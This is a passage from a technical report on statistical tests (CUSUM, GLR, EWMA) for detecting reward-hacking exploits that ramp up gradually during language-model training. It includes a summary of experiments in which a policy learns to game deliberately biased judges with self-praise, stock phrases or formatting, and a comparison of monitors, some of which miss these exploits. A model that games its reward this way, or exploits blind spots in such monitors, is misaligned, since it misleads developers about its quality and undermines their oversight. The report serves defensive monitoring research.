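In the ramp series from the first section, where β = 0.2 from observation 4, the filter with the correct start has W = 27.4 and A = 140 at observation 10. The estimated slope is therefore 0.196, and the evidence is 2.68, close to the expected 2.8. But the evidence is between 2.5 and 2.8 for every start from observation 1 to observation 9, and it is largest for a much steeper ramp that starts at observation 9. Seven observations into the ramp, the data do not distinguish an old, shallow ramp from a new, steep one (own calculation).

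In simulations by Cao and colleagues, the triangular weights did not significantly reduce the detection delay compared with a test designed for jumps. But they gave a much better estimate of when the ramp started, which would help developers decide which checkpoint to return to.

Cao and colleagues warn against differencing the series before testing for a ramp. Subtracting each observation from the next gives differences with a constant mean of β, so ordinary CUSUM applies, but it also doubles the variance. In simulated readings from an aircraft engine, a trend that was plain in the original series almost disappeared after differencing. Summing successive differences also leaves only the last observation minus the first, because everything in between cancels. This difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4 noise units. A ramp with a slope of 0.01 needs 141 observations to climb that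 far, while the cube-root law predicts an alarm after 82 (own calculation).

Liang and colleagues prove that a GLR test that estimates the slope can still attain g⁻¹(b) to first order, and in their simulations of exponential growth it was nearly as fast as a test given the growth rate. But estimating the slope also makes the threshold harder to choose, because the known guarantees are loose. For 100 sensors, a window of 200 observations and γ = 5,000, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives a threshold of about 105 (own calculation), but 46.3 was enough in their simulations. It is therefore better to set the threshold by simulation.

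First-order optimality can be a poor guide in practice. Yakir and colleagues construct a test that needs no knowledge of the shape of the growth, because it uses each observation as the estimate of the next one's mean. They prove that this test is asymptotically optimal for any change that grows as a power of time. But its evidence per observation averages roughly (μ² − 1)/2 when the mean has moved by μ noise units, which is negative until the mean has moved by a full noise unit. On a ramp with a slope of 0.001, the evidence would start to accumulate only after about 1,000 observations, well past the limit of 381 (own calculation). The theorem applies to false-alarm intervals so long that the mean has moved by many noise units before any test can raise an alarm.

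### Why the ramp test cannot restart at zero

CUSUM's recursion works for jumps because each new observation adds the same amount to the evidence for every earlier candidate start time. If one start time has less evidence than a later one, it always will, so the test can discard it. On a ramp, an earlier start time implies a higher current mean, so the same observation adds different amounts for different start times.

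The table shows the total log-likelihood ratio after each observation for four possible starts in the ramp series, assuming a known slope of 0.2 (own calculation).

| Supposed start | After 7 | After 8 | After 9 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | −0.62 | 1.34 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 0.62 | −0.38 | 1.42 | 2.68 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.22 | 1.38 | 2.58 |
| 9 | – | – | 0.40 | 0.96 |

Observation 8 is low by chance, at −0.5, and leaves the total for every possible start below zero. CUSUM would restart there, and its evidence by observation 10 would be only 0.96, compared with 2.68, counted from the correct start, for a test that keeps the old starts. Liang and colleagues make the same point with an exponential change and three observations, 1, 0 and 10. The most likely start is observation 2 after the second observation, but it moves back to observation 1 after the third.

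A ramp test therefore has to track many candidate starts. Updating W for each start takes only one multiplication and one addition per observation. With 300 audit labels and no forgetting, the whole run takes about 45,000 such updates, so computation is no more of an obstacle than it is for the GLR test for jumps.

Hüselitz and colleagues show that a test can monitor even fast streams without a growing memory. Their test keeps sums for three consecutive blocks of observations and drops the oldest block when the third is full, so computation and storage per observation stay constant. But it uses one preset lookback length instead of searching for the best starting point. They recommend running a short and a long version together when the speed of the change is unknown.

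### Ramps too slow for the window

The delay (6b/β²)^(1/3) grows without limit as β approaches zero, so no test can be guaranteed to detect every ramp within a fixed number of observations.

Limiting the search to starts within the last w observations, as Liang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both do, makes the deadline explicit. A ramp produces enough evidence within one window only if β²w³/6 is at least b, which means

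β ≥ √(6b/w³)

With γ = 10,000, the slowest such ramp has a slope of about 0.0074 for a window of 100 observations, 0.0014 for 300 and 0.00024 for 1,000 (own calculation).

Slower ramps do not escape for good if they keep climbing, because the mean inside the window eventually gets high enough. But the delay then follows a less favourable law:

delay ≈ w/3 + (2/β)·√(2b/(3w))

When the window is much too short, the detection delay grows in proportion to 1/β instead of 1/β^(2/3), where β is the ramp's slope. With a window of 100, a ramp of slope 0.0001 takes about 5,000 observations to detect, by which point it has reached a height of 0.5. An unlimited search detects it after 1,768 observations, at a height of 0.18. In effect, the test with the short window detects a ramp only once it reaches a fixed height. A window that is moderately too short does little harm. At half the length the cube-root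 law calls for, the delay increases by 11% (own calculation). With a few hundred audit labels, there is no computational reason to use a window.

Another option is to choose in advance the least favourable growth path worth catching and design the test for it. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) gives conditions under which a CUSUM designed this way is asymptotically optimal, including for changes whose divergence keeps growing.

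An updating baseline causes a similar loss that is easier to overlook. Browne warns that a test that keeps re-estimating normal behaviour can absorb the start of a slow drift into its baseline and detect the change late or never. Suppose the baseline is the average of the last 200 observations. On a ramp with a slope of 0.001, it trails the current mean by 0.1 noise units, however far the ramp has climbed (own calculation). The ramp is then as hard to detect as a permanent jump of 0.1, one of the hardest cases in the earlier tables.

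Freezing the baseline avoids this only if the stream was level to begin with. In a training run it may not be, since honest learning can also change the average gap between judge and audit. Yakir and colleagues point out that if the baseline has an unknown slope, a stream with no change looks exactly like one that changed at the very beginning. An exploit that starts to grow at the first training step would then be undetectable from the slope alone. Even when the exploit starts later, the test needs a long record from before it. In the analysis by Hüselitz and colleagues, when the baseline slope is unknown, the number of baseline observations that suffices grows like n^(2/3) for detecting a jump and like n^(8/9) for detecting a change of slope, apart from logarithmic factors.

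### Growth that accelerates or levels off

A straight line may not be the right shape for an exploit. Training reinforces what earns reward, so early growth may be closer to exponential. For that case, Liang and colleagues assume that the mean is a noise units before the change and grows by a factor of e^θ with each observation after it. Their theorem then gives

delay ≈ (1/(2θ)) · log(2b/a²)

The false-alarm interval hardly affects the delay, because b is already a logarithm and the formula takes the logarithm again. The starting size also has little effect, since dividing a by ten adds only 2.3/θ observations. Their main simulation uses a = 0.001 and θ = 0.4, for which the formula predicts a delay of about 21 observations when γ = 10,000, compared with about 610 for a linear ramp with the same first step. In the simulated case, the mean has moved by about three noise units by the time of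 detection (own calculation), so the change is already large despite the short delay.

The first-order formula is less reliable when exponential growth is slower. For a = 0.01 and θ = 0.01, it gives 606 observations, but summing the divergence directly gives about 414, by which point the mean is 0.62 noise units above its old level (own calculation). The formula omits a constant factor inside the logarithm, which would be negligible only if b were enormous.

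No exploit can grow forever, because it cannot appear in more than 100% of outputs. Brucks and colleagues analyse a mean that rises towards a ceiling. Once it is near the ceiling, each observation adds about the same amount of evidence, and for very large γ the delay is simply that of a jump to the ceiling. For realistic γ, the climb matters as well. If a linear ramp stops at a height of H noise units before the test has gathered enough evidence, the delay is approximately

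2b/H² + 2H/(3β)

For a slope of 0.001 and γ = 10,000, a ceiling of 0.3 raises the delay only from 381 to 405 observations. A ceiling of 0.1 raises it to about 1,900 (own calculation). With the figures assumed earlier for the self-praise exploit, a ceiling of 0.3 means the exploit spreads to about a tenth of all outputs, as might happen if it works only on the hardest prompts. A ceiling of 0.1 means it spreads to about a thirtieth, and the delay then depends almost entirely on the ceiling rather than the slope.

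## Calculations and simulations of jump tests applied to ramps

Su, Shu and Tsui (2011) point out in *Adaptive EWMA procedures for monitoring processes subject to linear drifts* that gradual change is common in industry, where tools wear out slowly, but that standard control charts mostly target step changes. A developer who audits a training run with standard methods will therefore probably apply a test for jumps to what may be a ramp. The difference in shape weakens detection very little. Setting the test for the wrong size of change weakens it more, and comparing each new observation with a baseline that follows the ramp can remove nearly all of the test's ability to detect the change.

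### A CUSUM set for the wrong size

On a ramp, the nth observation adds an average of δ(βn − δ/2) to a CUSUM designed for a jump of δ. The sum therefore tends to fall until the ramp reaches half the assumed jump, which takes δ/(2β) observations.

Suppose for now that the observations follow their means exactly, with no noise. The sum then stays at zero until the ramp reaches δ/2. Over the next m observations it grows to about δβm²/2, which reaches b when m = √(2b/(δβ)). The total is

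delay ≈ δ/(2β) + √(2b/(δβ))

The first term is the time during which the test gains no evidence. It grows in proportion to 1/β, faster than the delay of a test matched to the ramp, which grows in proportion to 1/β^(2/3). With δ = 0.5 and γ = 10,000, the formula gives a delay of 442 observations for a slope of 0.001 and 3,107 for a slope of 0.0001. In the slower case, the first 2,500 observations contribute no evidence.

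The table compares three designs with the best choice of δ and with the matched test. All figures assume no noise and a threshold of b = 9.21 (own calculation).

| Slope β | CUSUM, δ = 1 | CUSUM, δ = 0.5 | CUSUM, δ = 0.1 | CUSUM, best δ | Matched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93 | 86 | 141 | 85 (δ = 0.57) | 82 |
| 0.001 | 636 | 442 | 479 | 396 (δ = 0.26) | 381 |
| 0.0001 | 5,429 | 3,107 | 1,857 | 1,839 (δ = 0.12) | 1,768 |

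The best δ is (2bβ)^(1/3), which is two thirds of the ramp's height at the alarm. With that choice, a CUSUM takes 4% longer to detect the ramp than the test matched to it.

Because the best δ varies with the cube root of the slope, misjudging the slope has a limited effect on the delay. If the slope is eight times steeper or shallower than the designer expected, δ is wrong by a factor of two, and the delay is 11% to 14% longer than with the best δ. If δ is four times too small, the delay is 42% longer, and if it is four times too large, 67% longer. Under the noise-free formula, it is therefore safer to choose a small δ than a large one when the slope is uncertain.

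### A test of the wrong shape

The GLR test for jumps chooses the size itself, but it still fits a flat line to a sloping one. Suppose the ramp has run for n observations and the test considers the last m. Without noise, they add up to S = β(nm − m²/2), so the evidence for a jump is

S²/(2m) = β²m(n − m/2)²/2

A short window covers only the highest part of the ramp but contains few observations, while a long one includes the low early part, which lowers the average. The evidence is largest, at 4β²n³/27, when the window length is m = 2n/3. This is 8/9 of the β²n³/6 that the matched test accumulates.

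The jump test loses a ninth of the evidence on a ramp, but this delays detection only slightly because the evidence grows with the cube of time. The test needs (9/8)^(1/3) = 1.04 times as many observations, or 396 instead of 381 for a slope of 0.001. This is the same 4% increase as for the best CUSUM, because the GLR test in effect searches for the best δ.

Assuming a jump when the change is a ramp does more harm to the estimate of when the change began. The best-fitting jump starts a third of the way up the ramp, so in this example the test would date the start 132 observations too late. This is consistent with the simulations of Cao and colleagues, in which ramp-shaped weights mainly improved the estimate of the start.

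Studies of control charts mostly agree that the shape of a change has little effect on how quickly it is detected. A Shewhart chart, the oldest kind, compares each new observation or small batch with a fixed limit and has no memory. *Run length comparisons of Shewhart X charts* reported the surprising result that plain Shewhart charts performed almost identically to charts built from the most powerful tests for a trend. Because a chart without memory can make little use of a change's shape, this is weak evidence about CUSUM or GLR charts. Reynolds and Lou took a GLR chart designed for jumps and tested it on sustained shifts, temporary shifts and drifts. Overall, it did at least as well as combinations of Shewhart and CUSUM charts, without requiring the user to choose the size of change to detect.

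A GLR chart that fits a ramp does have an advantage when the change is a ramp. Xu, Wang and Reynolds (2013) developed such a chart in *A Generalized Likelihood Ratio Control Chart for Monitoring the Process Mean*. A dissertation on the same design, *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, reports that it detected drifts sooner than the jump version and estimated their start more accurately over a wide range of drift rates. The calculation above suggests the gain in detection time should be only a few per cent. The ramp chart also estimates the slope when it raises an alarm, which would show developers how fast the exploit is growing.

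### Why real alarms come earlier

The noise-free formula for CUSUM overestimates the detection delay because it assumes the sum stays at zero until the ramp reaches δ/2. In practice, chance runs of high observations lift the sum above zero, and the negative average increment brings it back down. As the ramp climbs towards δ/2, the average increment gets closer to zero, so the sum rises higher and stays up longer. An alarm therefore becomes likely well before the average increment turns positive.

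Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, prove that if the mean is constant at some μ below δ/2 and the threshold h is high, the mean time to an alarm is roughly e^(h(1 − 2μ/δ)), apart from factors that vary more slowly. The exponent is h when there is no change (μ = 0) and falls linearly to zero as μ rises to δ/2.

Published calculations for actual ramps confirm the effect. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, part of a statistics package's documentation, reproduces results from a 2009 comparison of charts by Zou, Liu and Wang. The results are average run lengths, the mean number of observations before an alarm. The ramp starts with the first observation, so the run length equals the detection delay. Control charts scale CUSUM differently, with a reference value k = δ/2 and a threshold of h/δ. One chart has k = 0.25 and a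 threshold of 9.66, so δ = 0.5 and h = 4.83. Its false-alarm interval is about 1,730 observations.

The noise-free column below applies the formula with this chart's own threshold. The last column is an own calculation that does include noise.

| Slope β | Noise-free formula | Published delay | Calculation with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 697 | 345 | 342 |
| 0.001 | 389 | 231 | 230 |
| 0.005 | 112 | 86.6 | 87 |
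| 0.01 | 69 | 56.9 | 57 |

For the two slowest ramps, the average alarm came before the ramp had even reached δ/2, which takes 500 and 250 observations.

The calculation with noise treats the ramp as a staircase of very small jumps. At each observation, it sets the chance of an alarm to 1 divided by the mean time to an alarm if the mean stayed at its current height μ. A standard approximation for that time is

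(e^(−2ΔH) + 2ΔH − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = μ − δ/2 and H = h/δ + 1.17

The 1.17 corrects for the sum jumping past the threshold instead of landing on it. For this chart, the mean time to an alarm is about 1,740 observations at a height of 0, 360 at 0.125 and 117 at 0.25. The staircase is approximate because a real sum takes time to respond to each step, but it also comes within 1% of the published delays for a chart with δ = 1, at slopes of 0.0005 and 0.01.

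For γ = 10,000, the same method gives more realistic delays with the thresholds that CUSUM actually needs, which are 7.36 for a jump of 1 and 6.56 for a jump of 0.5 (own calculation).

| Slope β | δ = 1, noise-free | δ = 1, with noise | δ = 0.5, noise-free | δ = 0.5, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93 | 72 | 86 | 66 |
| 0.001 | 636 | 380 | 442 | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 5,429 | 1,800 | 3,107 | 1,400 |

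Noise shortens the detection delay most for the tests that are most poorly tuned to the ramp. With noise, a CUSUM tuned for a jump of 1 takes about 1.3 times as long to detect the slowest ramp as one tuned for a jump of 0.5, compared with 1.75 times as long without noise.

Some of this improvement is spurious, because an alarm that would have come anyway counts as a detection if it comes after the ramp starts. With γ = 10,000, an unchanged stream has a 13% chance of an alarm within 1,400 observations. The problem is larger for the published chart. On its slowest ramp, about half of all runs have an alarm by observation 345, but so would 18% of runs with no change (own calculation).

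Several of these delays are also shorter than the cube-root law gives for the matched test, although no CUSUM for jumps should beat that test. For γ = 1,730 and a slope of 0.001, the law gives 355 observations, whereas the ordinary CUSUM took 231. The law ignores noise too, and it assumes a threshold of b, which is higher than necessary. It is therefore not a lower limit on the delay at practical false-alarm intervals.

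### Charts with a fading memory

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart tracks a running average in which old observations gradually lose weight:

Z_n = (1 − λ)Z_{n−1} + λx_n

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart raises an alarm when its statistic Z crosses a fixed limit. The smoothing weight λ has the same role as δ in CUSUM: a smaller λ gives the chart a longer memory and suits smaller changes. On a long ramp, Z trails the current mean by (1 − λ)/λ observations, or about 28 for λ = 0.035 and 3 for λ = 0.23.

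Zou, Liu and Wang compare three CUSUM and three EWMA charts for upward changes, all with a false-alarm interval of about 1,730. Knoth reproduces the EWMA results in *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*. The table gives delays as numbers of observations.

| Slope β | CUSUM, δ = 0.5 | CUSUM, δ = 1 | CUSUM, δ = 1.5 | EWMA, λ = 0.035 | EWMA, λ = 0.11 | EWMA, λ = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
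| 0.0005 | 345 | 412 | 470 | 317 | 377 | 440 |
| 0.001 | 231 | 275 | 317 | 215 | 253 | 297 |
| 0.005 | 86.6 | 98.6 | 112 | 83.6 | 92.6 | 106 |
| 0.01 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 66.1 |
| 0.05 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 21.1 | 22.0 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 13.9 | 13.8 |

A chart set for too large a change detects every slow ramp later, but the added delay is much smaller than the noise-free formula predicts. For a slope of 0.001, the formula gives a delay of 838 observations with δ = 1.5, more than twice the 389 it gives with δ = 0.5, whereas the published delays differ by 37%. Above a slope of about 0.05, the larger δ begins to give shorter delays, but only by an observation or two.

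The choice between CUSUM and EWMA matters less than the setting of either one. On the slowest ramp, the EWMA chart with the longest memory is 8% faster than the CUSUM with δ = 0.5, but only 2% faster at a slope of 0.01.

In theory for jumps, the two rank in the opposite order. Srivastava and Wu, in *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift*, found EWMA less efficient than both CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts when the false-alarm interval is large. They measured the delay for a change that comes after the test has been running for a long time, while the delays in the table assume that the change is there from the start. That assumption may favor EWMA, because its average starts at exactly zero. When a change comes later, the average may be well below zero and have to climb back first. Knoth (2024), in *Some stylized facts of the conditional expected delay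 (CED)*, considers the mean delay, given no alarm before the change, a more appropriate measure of detection power than run lengths counted from the first observation.

Knoth lists simulations for one two-sided EWMA chart with λ = 0.1 and a false-alarm interval of about 370. A ramp with a slope of 0.1 took 12.99 observations to detect when it began at once and 12.78 when it began at observation 51. The starting point made hardly any difference here, but this ramp is steep, and the simulations include no slower ones.

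Older results support the same conclusion about tuning. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) compared Shewhart, CUSUM, EWMA and other charts. Its three EWMA charts, again two-sided, had a false-alarm interval of 465 observations. With λ = 0.133, 0.25 and 0.5, they took 54, 60 and 71 observations to detect a trend with a slope of 0.01. The chart with the longest memory (λ = 0.133) remained the fastest of the three up to a slope of about 0.1.

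Gan's 1991 EWMA results show where detection on a ramp is no longer very informative. His charts are two-sided and have a false-alarm interval of 500.

| Slope β | λ = 0.676 | λ = 0.242 | λ = 0.047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 482 | 460 | 424 |
| 0.001 | 289 | 231 | 185 |
| 0.01 | 81.7 | 61.3 | 52.7 |
| 0.1 | 17.0 | 14.2 | 15.3 |
| 1 | 4.09 | 4.28 | 5.25 |

For a slope of 0.0001, the ramp shortens the wait for an alarm by only 15% even with the best of the three tests, from 500 observations in an unchanged stream to 424. By observation 424 the ramp has risen 0.04 noise units, so nearly all of these alarms would have come without it. Readers can therefore learn little about power from a published delay of 424 unless they compare it with the 500 observations for an unchanged stream.

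Gan's 1992 CUSUM results use δ = 0.5 and a lower threshold, h = 4, which corresponds to a false-alarm interval of about 740 (own calculation). The detection delays were 475, 187 and 52 observations for slopes of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01.

Switching to the Shiryaev-Roberts test does not help much either. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Shiryaev-Roberts schemes under drift* gives delays from 100 million simulated runs of a version with δ = 1 and γ = 500. The delay was 177 observations for a slope of 0.001 and 50 for a slope of 0.01. The staircase calculation gives about 183 and 52 for a CUSUM with the same settings. Shiryaev-Roberts may be about 3% faster, though the calculation's error is perhaps 1%.

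### Cuscore charts and rankings that fail in practice

A designer who expects a particular pattern of change can build it into the test with a Cuscore (cumulative score) chart, which weights each observation by the expected size of the change at that point. A constant pattern gives an ordinary CUSUM, and the pattern 1, 2, 3, … gives the matched test for a ramp of known slope.

Han and Tsung (2005) compared Cuscore, CUSUM and GLR charts for changes in which the mean varies at first and then becomes constant. An exploit that stops spreading would also level off, unlike an endless ramp. In the simulations below, the mean starts at 80% of its final level and reaches that level within a few observations. All charts have a false-alarm interval of about 870, and CUSUM is set for δ = 1. One Cuscore chart and the GLR chart use the true, rising pattern. The other Cuscore chart uses a false one that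 falls from 1 to 1/4.

| Final level | CUSUM | Cuscore, true pattern | Cuscore, false pattern | GLR, true pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 325 | 368 | 184 | 380 |
| 0.3125 | 94.2 | 113 | 54.5 | 96.6 |
| 0.625 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 21.5 | 29.7 |
| 1.25 | 7.84 | 7.63 | 8.33 | 9.30 |

The Cuscore chart with the false pattern detected the smallest change twice as fast as the one with the true pattern, because matching the size of the change mattered far more than matching its shape. A Cuscore chart, like a CUSUM, accumulates evidence on average only once the mean exceeds half the level it is designed to detect. That threshold is 0.625 for the true pattern, which settles at 1.25, and 0.125 for the false pattern, which settles at 0.25.

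The GLR chart is not the fastest in any row. Yet Han and Tsung prove that, as the false-alarm interval grows without bound, it is faster than the other two charts at every final level except those the other two are set for. They explain the conflict by saying that an interval of 870 is not large enough for the theorem to apply.

This is because, for a change to a level μ below δ/2, the CUSUM delay grows roughly like γ^(1 − 2μ/δ), while the GLR delay grows only like log γ, so CUSUM eventually becomes slower as γ increases. At γ = 870, CUSUM was still faster for a level of 0.125, taking 325 observations compared with 380 for GLR. At γ = 10,000, GLR was faster in the earlier calculations for jumps, needing about 1,500 observations to detect a jump of 0.1, compared with about 2,800 for CUSUM with δ = 1. An audit with a few hundred labels is likely to operate between these two values of γ, so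 ranking the tests requires a simulation at the value the developer intends to use.

A similar caution applies to the generalized EWMA chart, which searches over smoothing weights much as the GLR test searches over jump sizes. Han and Tsung (2004), in *A generalized EWMA control chart and its comparison with the optimal EWMA*, prove that for very large γ it beats the best ordinary EWMA chart at every jump size. It also beats a CUSUM chart designed for a jump of size δ, unless the true jump lies between 0.7842δ and 1.3798δ. The GLR test does better still, except when the true jump is δ.

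To first order, a CUSUM set for δ takes r²/(2r − 1) times as long as GLR when the true jump is rδ. This ratio is 1.082 at both ends of the interval, so the limits above imply that the generalized EWMA chart is about 8% slower than GLR there (own calculation). A difference of 8% in a theoretical limit is too small to decide between two tests at a false-alarm interval of about a thousand, given that the same kind of theory ranked CUSUM and GLR in the wrong order.

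### A baseline that follows the ramp

All these charts compare the stream with a fixed level. A developer who doesn't know the normal gap between judge and audit, or who expects it to move for harmless reasons, may instead compare each new gap with an average of recent ones. On a ramp with slope β, if this baseline lags L observations behind, the difference stays constant at βL instead of growing.

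Suppose the baseline is the average of the last M observations. While it still contains old observations from before the change, the difference at the nth observation is

βn(1 − n/(2M))

The difference grows almost as fast as the ramp at first, then levels off at βM/2 when n reaches M. The evidence available up to that point is about β²M³/15. For M = 200 and γ = 10,000, this exceeds b only if the slope is at least 0.0042 (own calculation, which ignores noise in the path and in the baseline). The test detects steeper ramps before the difference levels off, while shallower ramps then leave only a small, constant difference to detect.

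For a slope of 0.001, the available evidence is only 0.5 by observation 200, and each later observation adds 0.005. The noise-free delay is then about 1,900 observations instead of 381, and the ramp reaches 1.9 noise units instead of 0.38. Noise again makes the alarm come earlier. A CUSUM designed for exactly the remaining difference of 0.1 would need about 605 observations, and the ramp would reach 0.6 noise units by then.

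A CUSUM designed for a larger jump does much worse. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 10,000, the mean time to an alarm is about 1,500 observations for a permanent difference of 0.1. With a rolling baseline, a slope of 0.0001 produces a difference of 0.01, which reduces the mean time only from 10,000 to about 8,200 (own calculation), so the test can hardly distinguish this ramp from no change. With a fixed baseline, the same test would detect the ramp after about 1,400 observations.

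Engineers see the same effect when they monitor data in which neighbouring observations are correlated. They often fit a forecasting model and monitor its errors, which should be independent until something changes. After a jump, the forecasts adapt to the new level and the errors shrink again. Tang (2011), in *Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes*, analyses this "forecast recovery" for a family of standard models. In one model, which is equivalent to forecasting with an exponentially weighted average, the error left by a jump falls by 10% with each observation and practically disappears after 50. He warns that a test that misses the change during this short window cannot detect it later.

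The total evidence in that window is at most about 2.6μ² for a jump of μ noise units, however long monitoring continues. In the noise-free calculation, a false-alarm interval of 10,000 requires evidence of 9.21, so a jump of 1 is never enough and the jump must be about 1.9 or more.

Tang's formula also covers ramps, although his examples are jumps. On a ramp with slope β, the forecast error rises to 10β and stays there. For a slope of 0.001, that is 0.01 noise units, a tenth of the error that a rolling average of 200 observations leaves. Differencing, which Cao and colleagues warn against, is the extreme case, because its forecast is the last observation and its error is β (own calculation).

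A delay between the baseline and the observations under test preserves more of the signal. If the baseline averages 200 observations but ends 300 observations before the present, it lags by about 400, and a slope of 0.001 leaves a difference of 0.4 instead of 0.1. But the first full comparison then requires 500 labels, more than the 300 in the training run considered earlier. With so few labels, it is more realistic to fix the baseline at the start of the run. An average of the first 50 labels does not change as the ramp rises, but it has a standard error of 0.14 noise units, and a ramp with a slope of 0.001 takes 140 observations to rise by that amount.

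## Training experiments that record how fast exploits grow

Recorded training runs contain both sudden and gradual exploits, sometimes within a single experiment. In one run, the share of high-scoring answers that contained an exploit rose by 40 percentage points in 18 training steps. In another run with the same model and training algorithm, it rose by 10 points in 140 steps. The fast rise follows an S-shaped curve, which can look like a jump or a ramp depending on how many audit labels fall within the rise.

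### Biases added to a judge on purpose

Both runs come from CHERRL, an environment that Wang and colleagues built to produce exploits with a known cause. A clean judge scores each answer against the rubric. Another judge checks only whether the answer has one particular feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

reward = clean score + α · (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

with α = 0.5 in the main experiments. The average gap between the reward and the clean score is therefore half the share of answers that earn the bonus. The researchers can calculate it exactly, without audit labels.

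The experiments tested four features, which were particular words or phrases (lexical), warm closing remarks (tone), self-praise, and a fixed three-part structure (format). Each was added separately to training on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions, for eight settings in total. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. Exploits took hold in six settings. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, probably because the policy rarely produces these features on those tasks, so training had little to reinforce.

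The researchers count an exploit as having begun when the average gap reaches a threshold and, at the same time, the feature appears in a minimum share of high-scoring answers, meaning those with a reward of at least 0.99. They combine three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four minimum shares (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gives 12 candidate onsets per run. The reference onset is the most common candidate, or the earliest of the most common if there is a tie.

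| Setting | Reference onset (step) | Earliest to latest candidate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. Within each dataset, features that appeared more often in successful answers took hold earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such features along with the successful answers that contain them. With three runs per dataset, this pattern is plausible but not established.

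### Fast and slow growth

Wang and colleagues report that use of the feature rose by "at least 40%" in the 100 steps after onset in every run except the format one. They do not specify whether this is a relative increase or percentage points, but their step-by-step figures point to percentage points. In the HealthBench lexical run, prevalence reached 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. In the format run, it reached 20% at step 171, 25% at step 224 and 30% at step 311. If the 40% were a relative increase, the format run would hardly be an exception, because its prevalence grew from 20% to about 27.7% in 100 steps, a relative increase of 38% (own calculation by interpolation).

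These percentages cover only high-scoring answers, so they probably overstate how far the exploit had spread. An answer with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to reach a reward of 0.99, while an answer without it needs 0.99. The gap thresholds are a better measure of the exploit's spread across all answers, since a gap of 0.08 means 16% of them earned the bonus and a gap of 0.12 means 24% did.

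The format exploit probably grew slowly because the policy had trouble producing the structure. When the researchers explicitly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. Increasing the bonus α did not speed up the format exploit, which took 140 to 143 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at α values of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. The lexical exploit on HealthBench took 29, 18 and 20 steps to rise from 20% to 60% at the same three values, so only the smallest bonus slowed it noticeably.

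### When does a ramp begin?

Changing the threshold moves the onset of the HealthBench lexical exploit by at most 4 steps, but it moves the onset of the format exploit by 142. The gap threshold probably accounts for nearly all of that range, since prevalence among high-scoring answers had already passed 20% at step 171. If so, the gap reached 0.08 at step 301 and did not reach 0.12 until step 443.

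A detection delay quoted for this run therefore means little without a definition of onset. An alarm at step 383 would come 82 steps after the earliest candidate onset but 60 steps before the latest. In the theory of ramps, the delay starts even earlier, when the mean first moves. If the gap had always grown at the pace implied by those two onsets, it would have started from zero at about step 17, and the delay would be 366 steps (own calculation). The real starting point is uncertain, because some answers have a three-part structure by chance and growth may not have been steady.

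The reference onset does not resolve the ambiguity. In five of the six runs it is the earliest of the 12 candidates, so it mostly reflects the loosest thresholds.

### Finding the onset in the training log

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches a log of prompts, answers, rubrics and rewards for the onset of the exploit. The agent is a language model with tools for reading and analysing files, and it has no access to the clean scores or the bonus. It typically compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the exploit, measures how often the pattern appears at intermediate steps, then searches more closely where the frequency rises.

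The agent was compared with fixed monitors, which read three answers, including the policy's written reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table shows results for the stronger version of the agent and for the monitor that did not see the rewards.

| Setting | Reference onset | Agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | no alarm |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 86 | no alarm |
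| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | no alarm |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent's errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run. General-purpose coding agents did worse, with total errors of 198 to 420 steps. Showing the rewards to the fixed monitor did not help, as it still missed three runs. The fixed monitor was also much less consistent: in repeated trials on four of the runs, its estimates had a standard deviation of about 164 steps, compared with about 8 for the agent (own calculation from the published variances).

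The agent reads the log after training has finished, so its estimates are not detection delays in the sense of the earlier sections. An estimate of step 75 does not mean that the agent would have raised an alarm at step 75. The test also does not measure false alarms, because it leaves out the two settings in which no exploit took hold. The agent sometimes dated the change well but misidentified it. For example, it attributed the HealthBench lexical exploit, a "feel free" closing phrase, to growing length.

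A theorem in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) covers training against a fixed checker that passes or fails each answer. Nothing in the training record depends on whether the accepted answers are really correct, so a monitor that relies only on the record cannot distinguish a run full of exploits from a run without any. It would detect exploits exactly as often as it raises false alarms. The agent can do better because its language model contains prior information about what a good answer looks like, which lets it recognise self-praise as padding. This would not help with an exploit that both the agent and the judge mistake for a good answer. Audit labels provide information about correctness directly.

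### Why growth tends to be S-shaped

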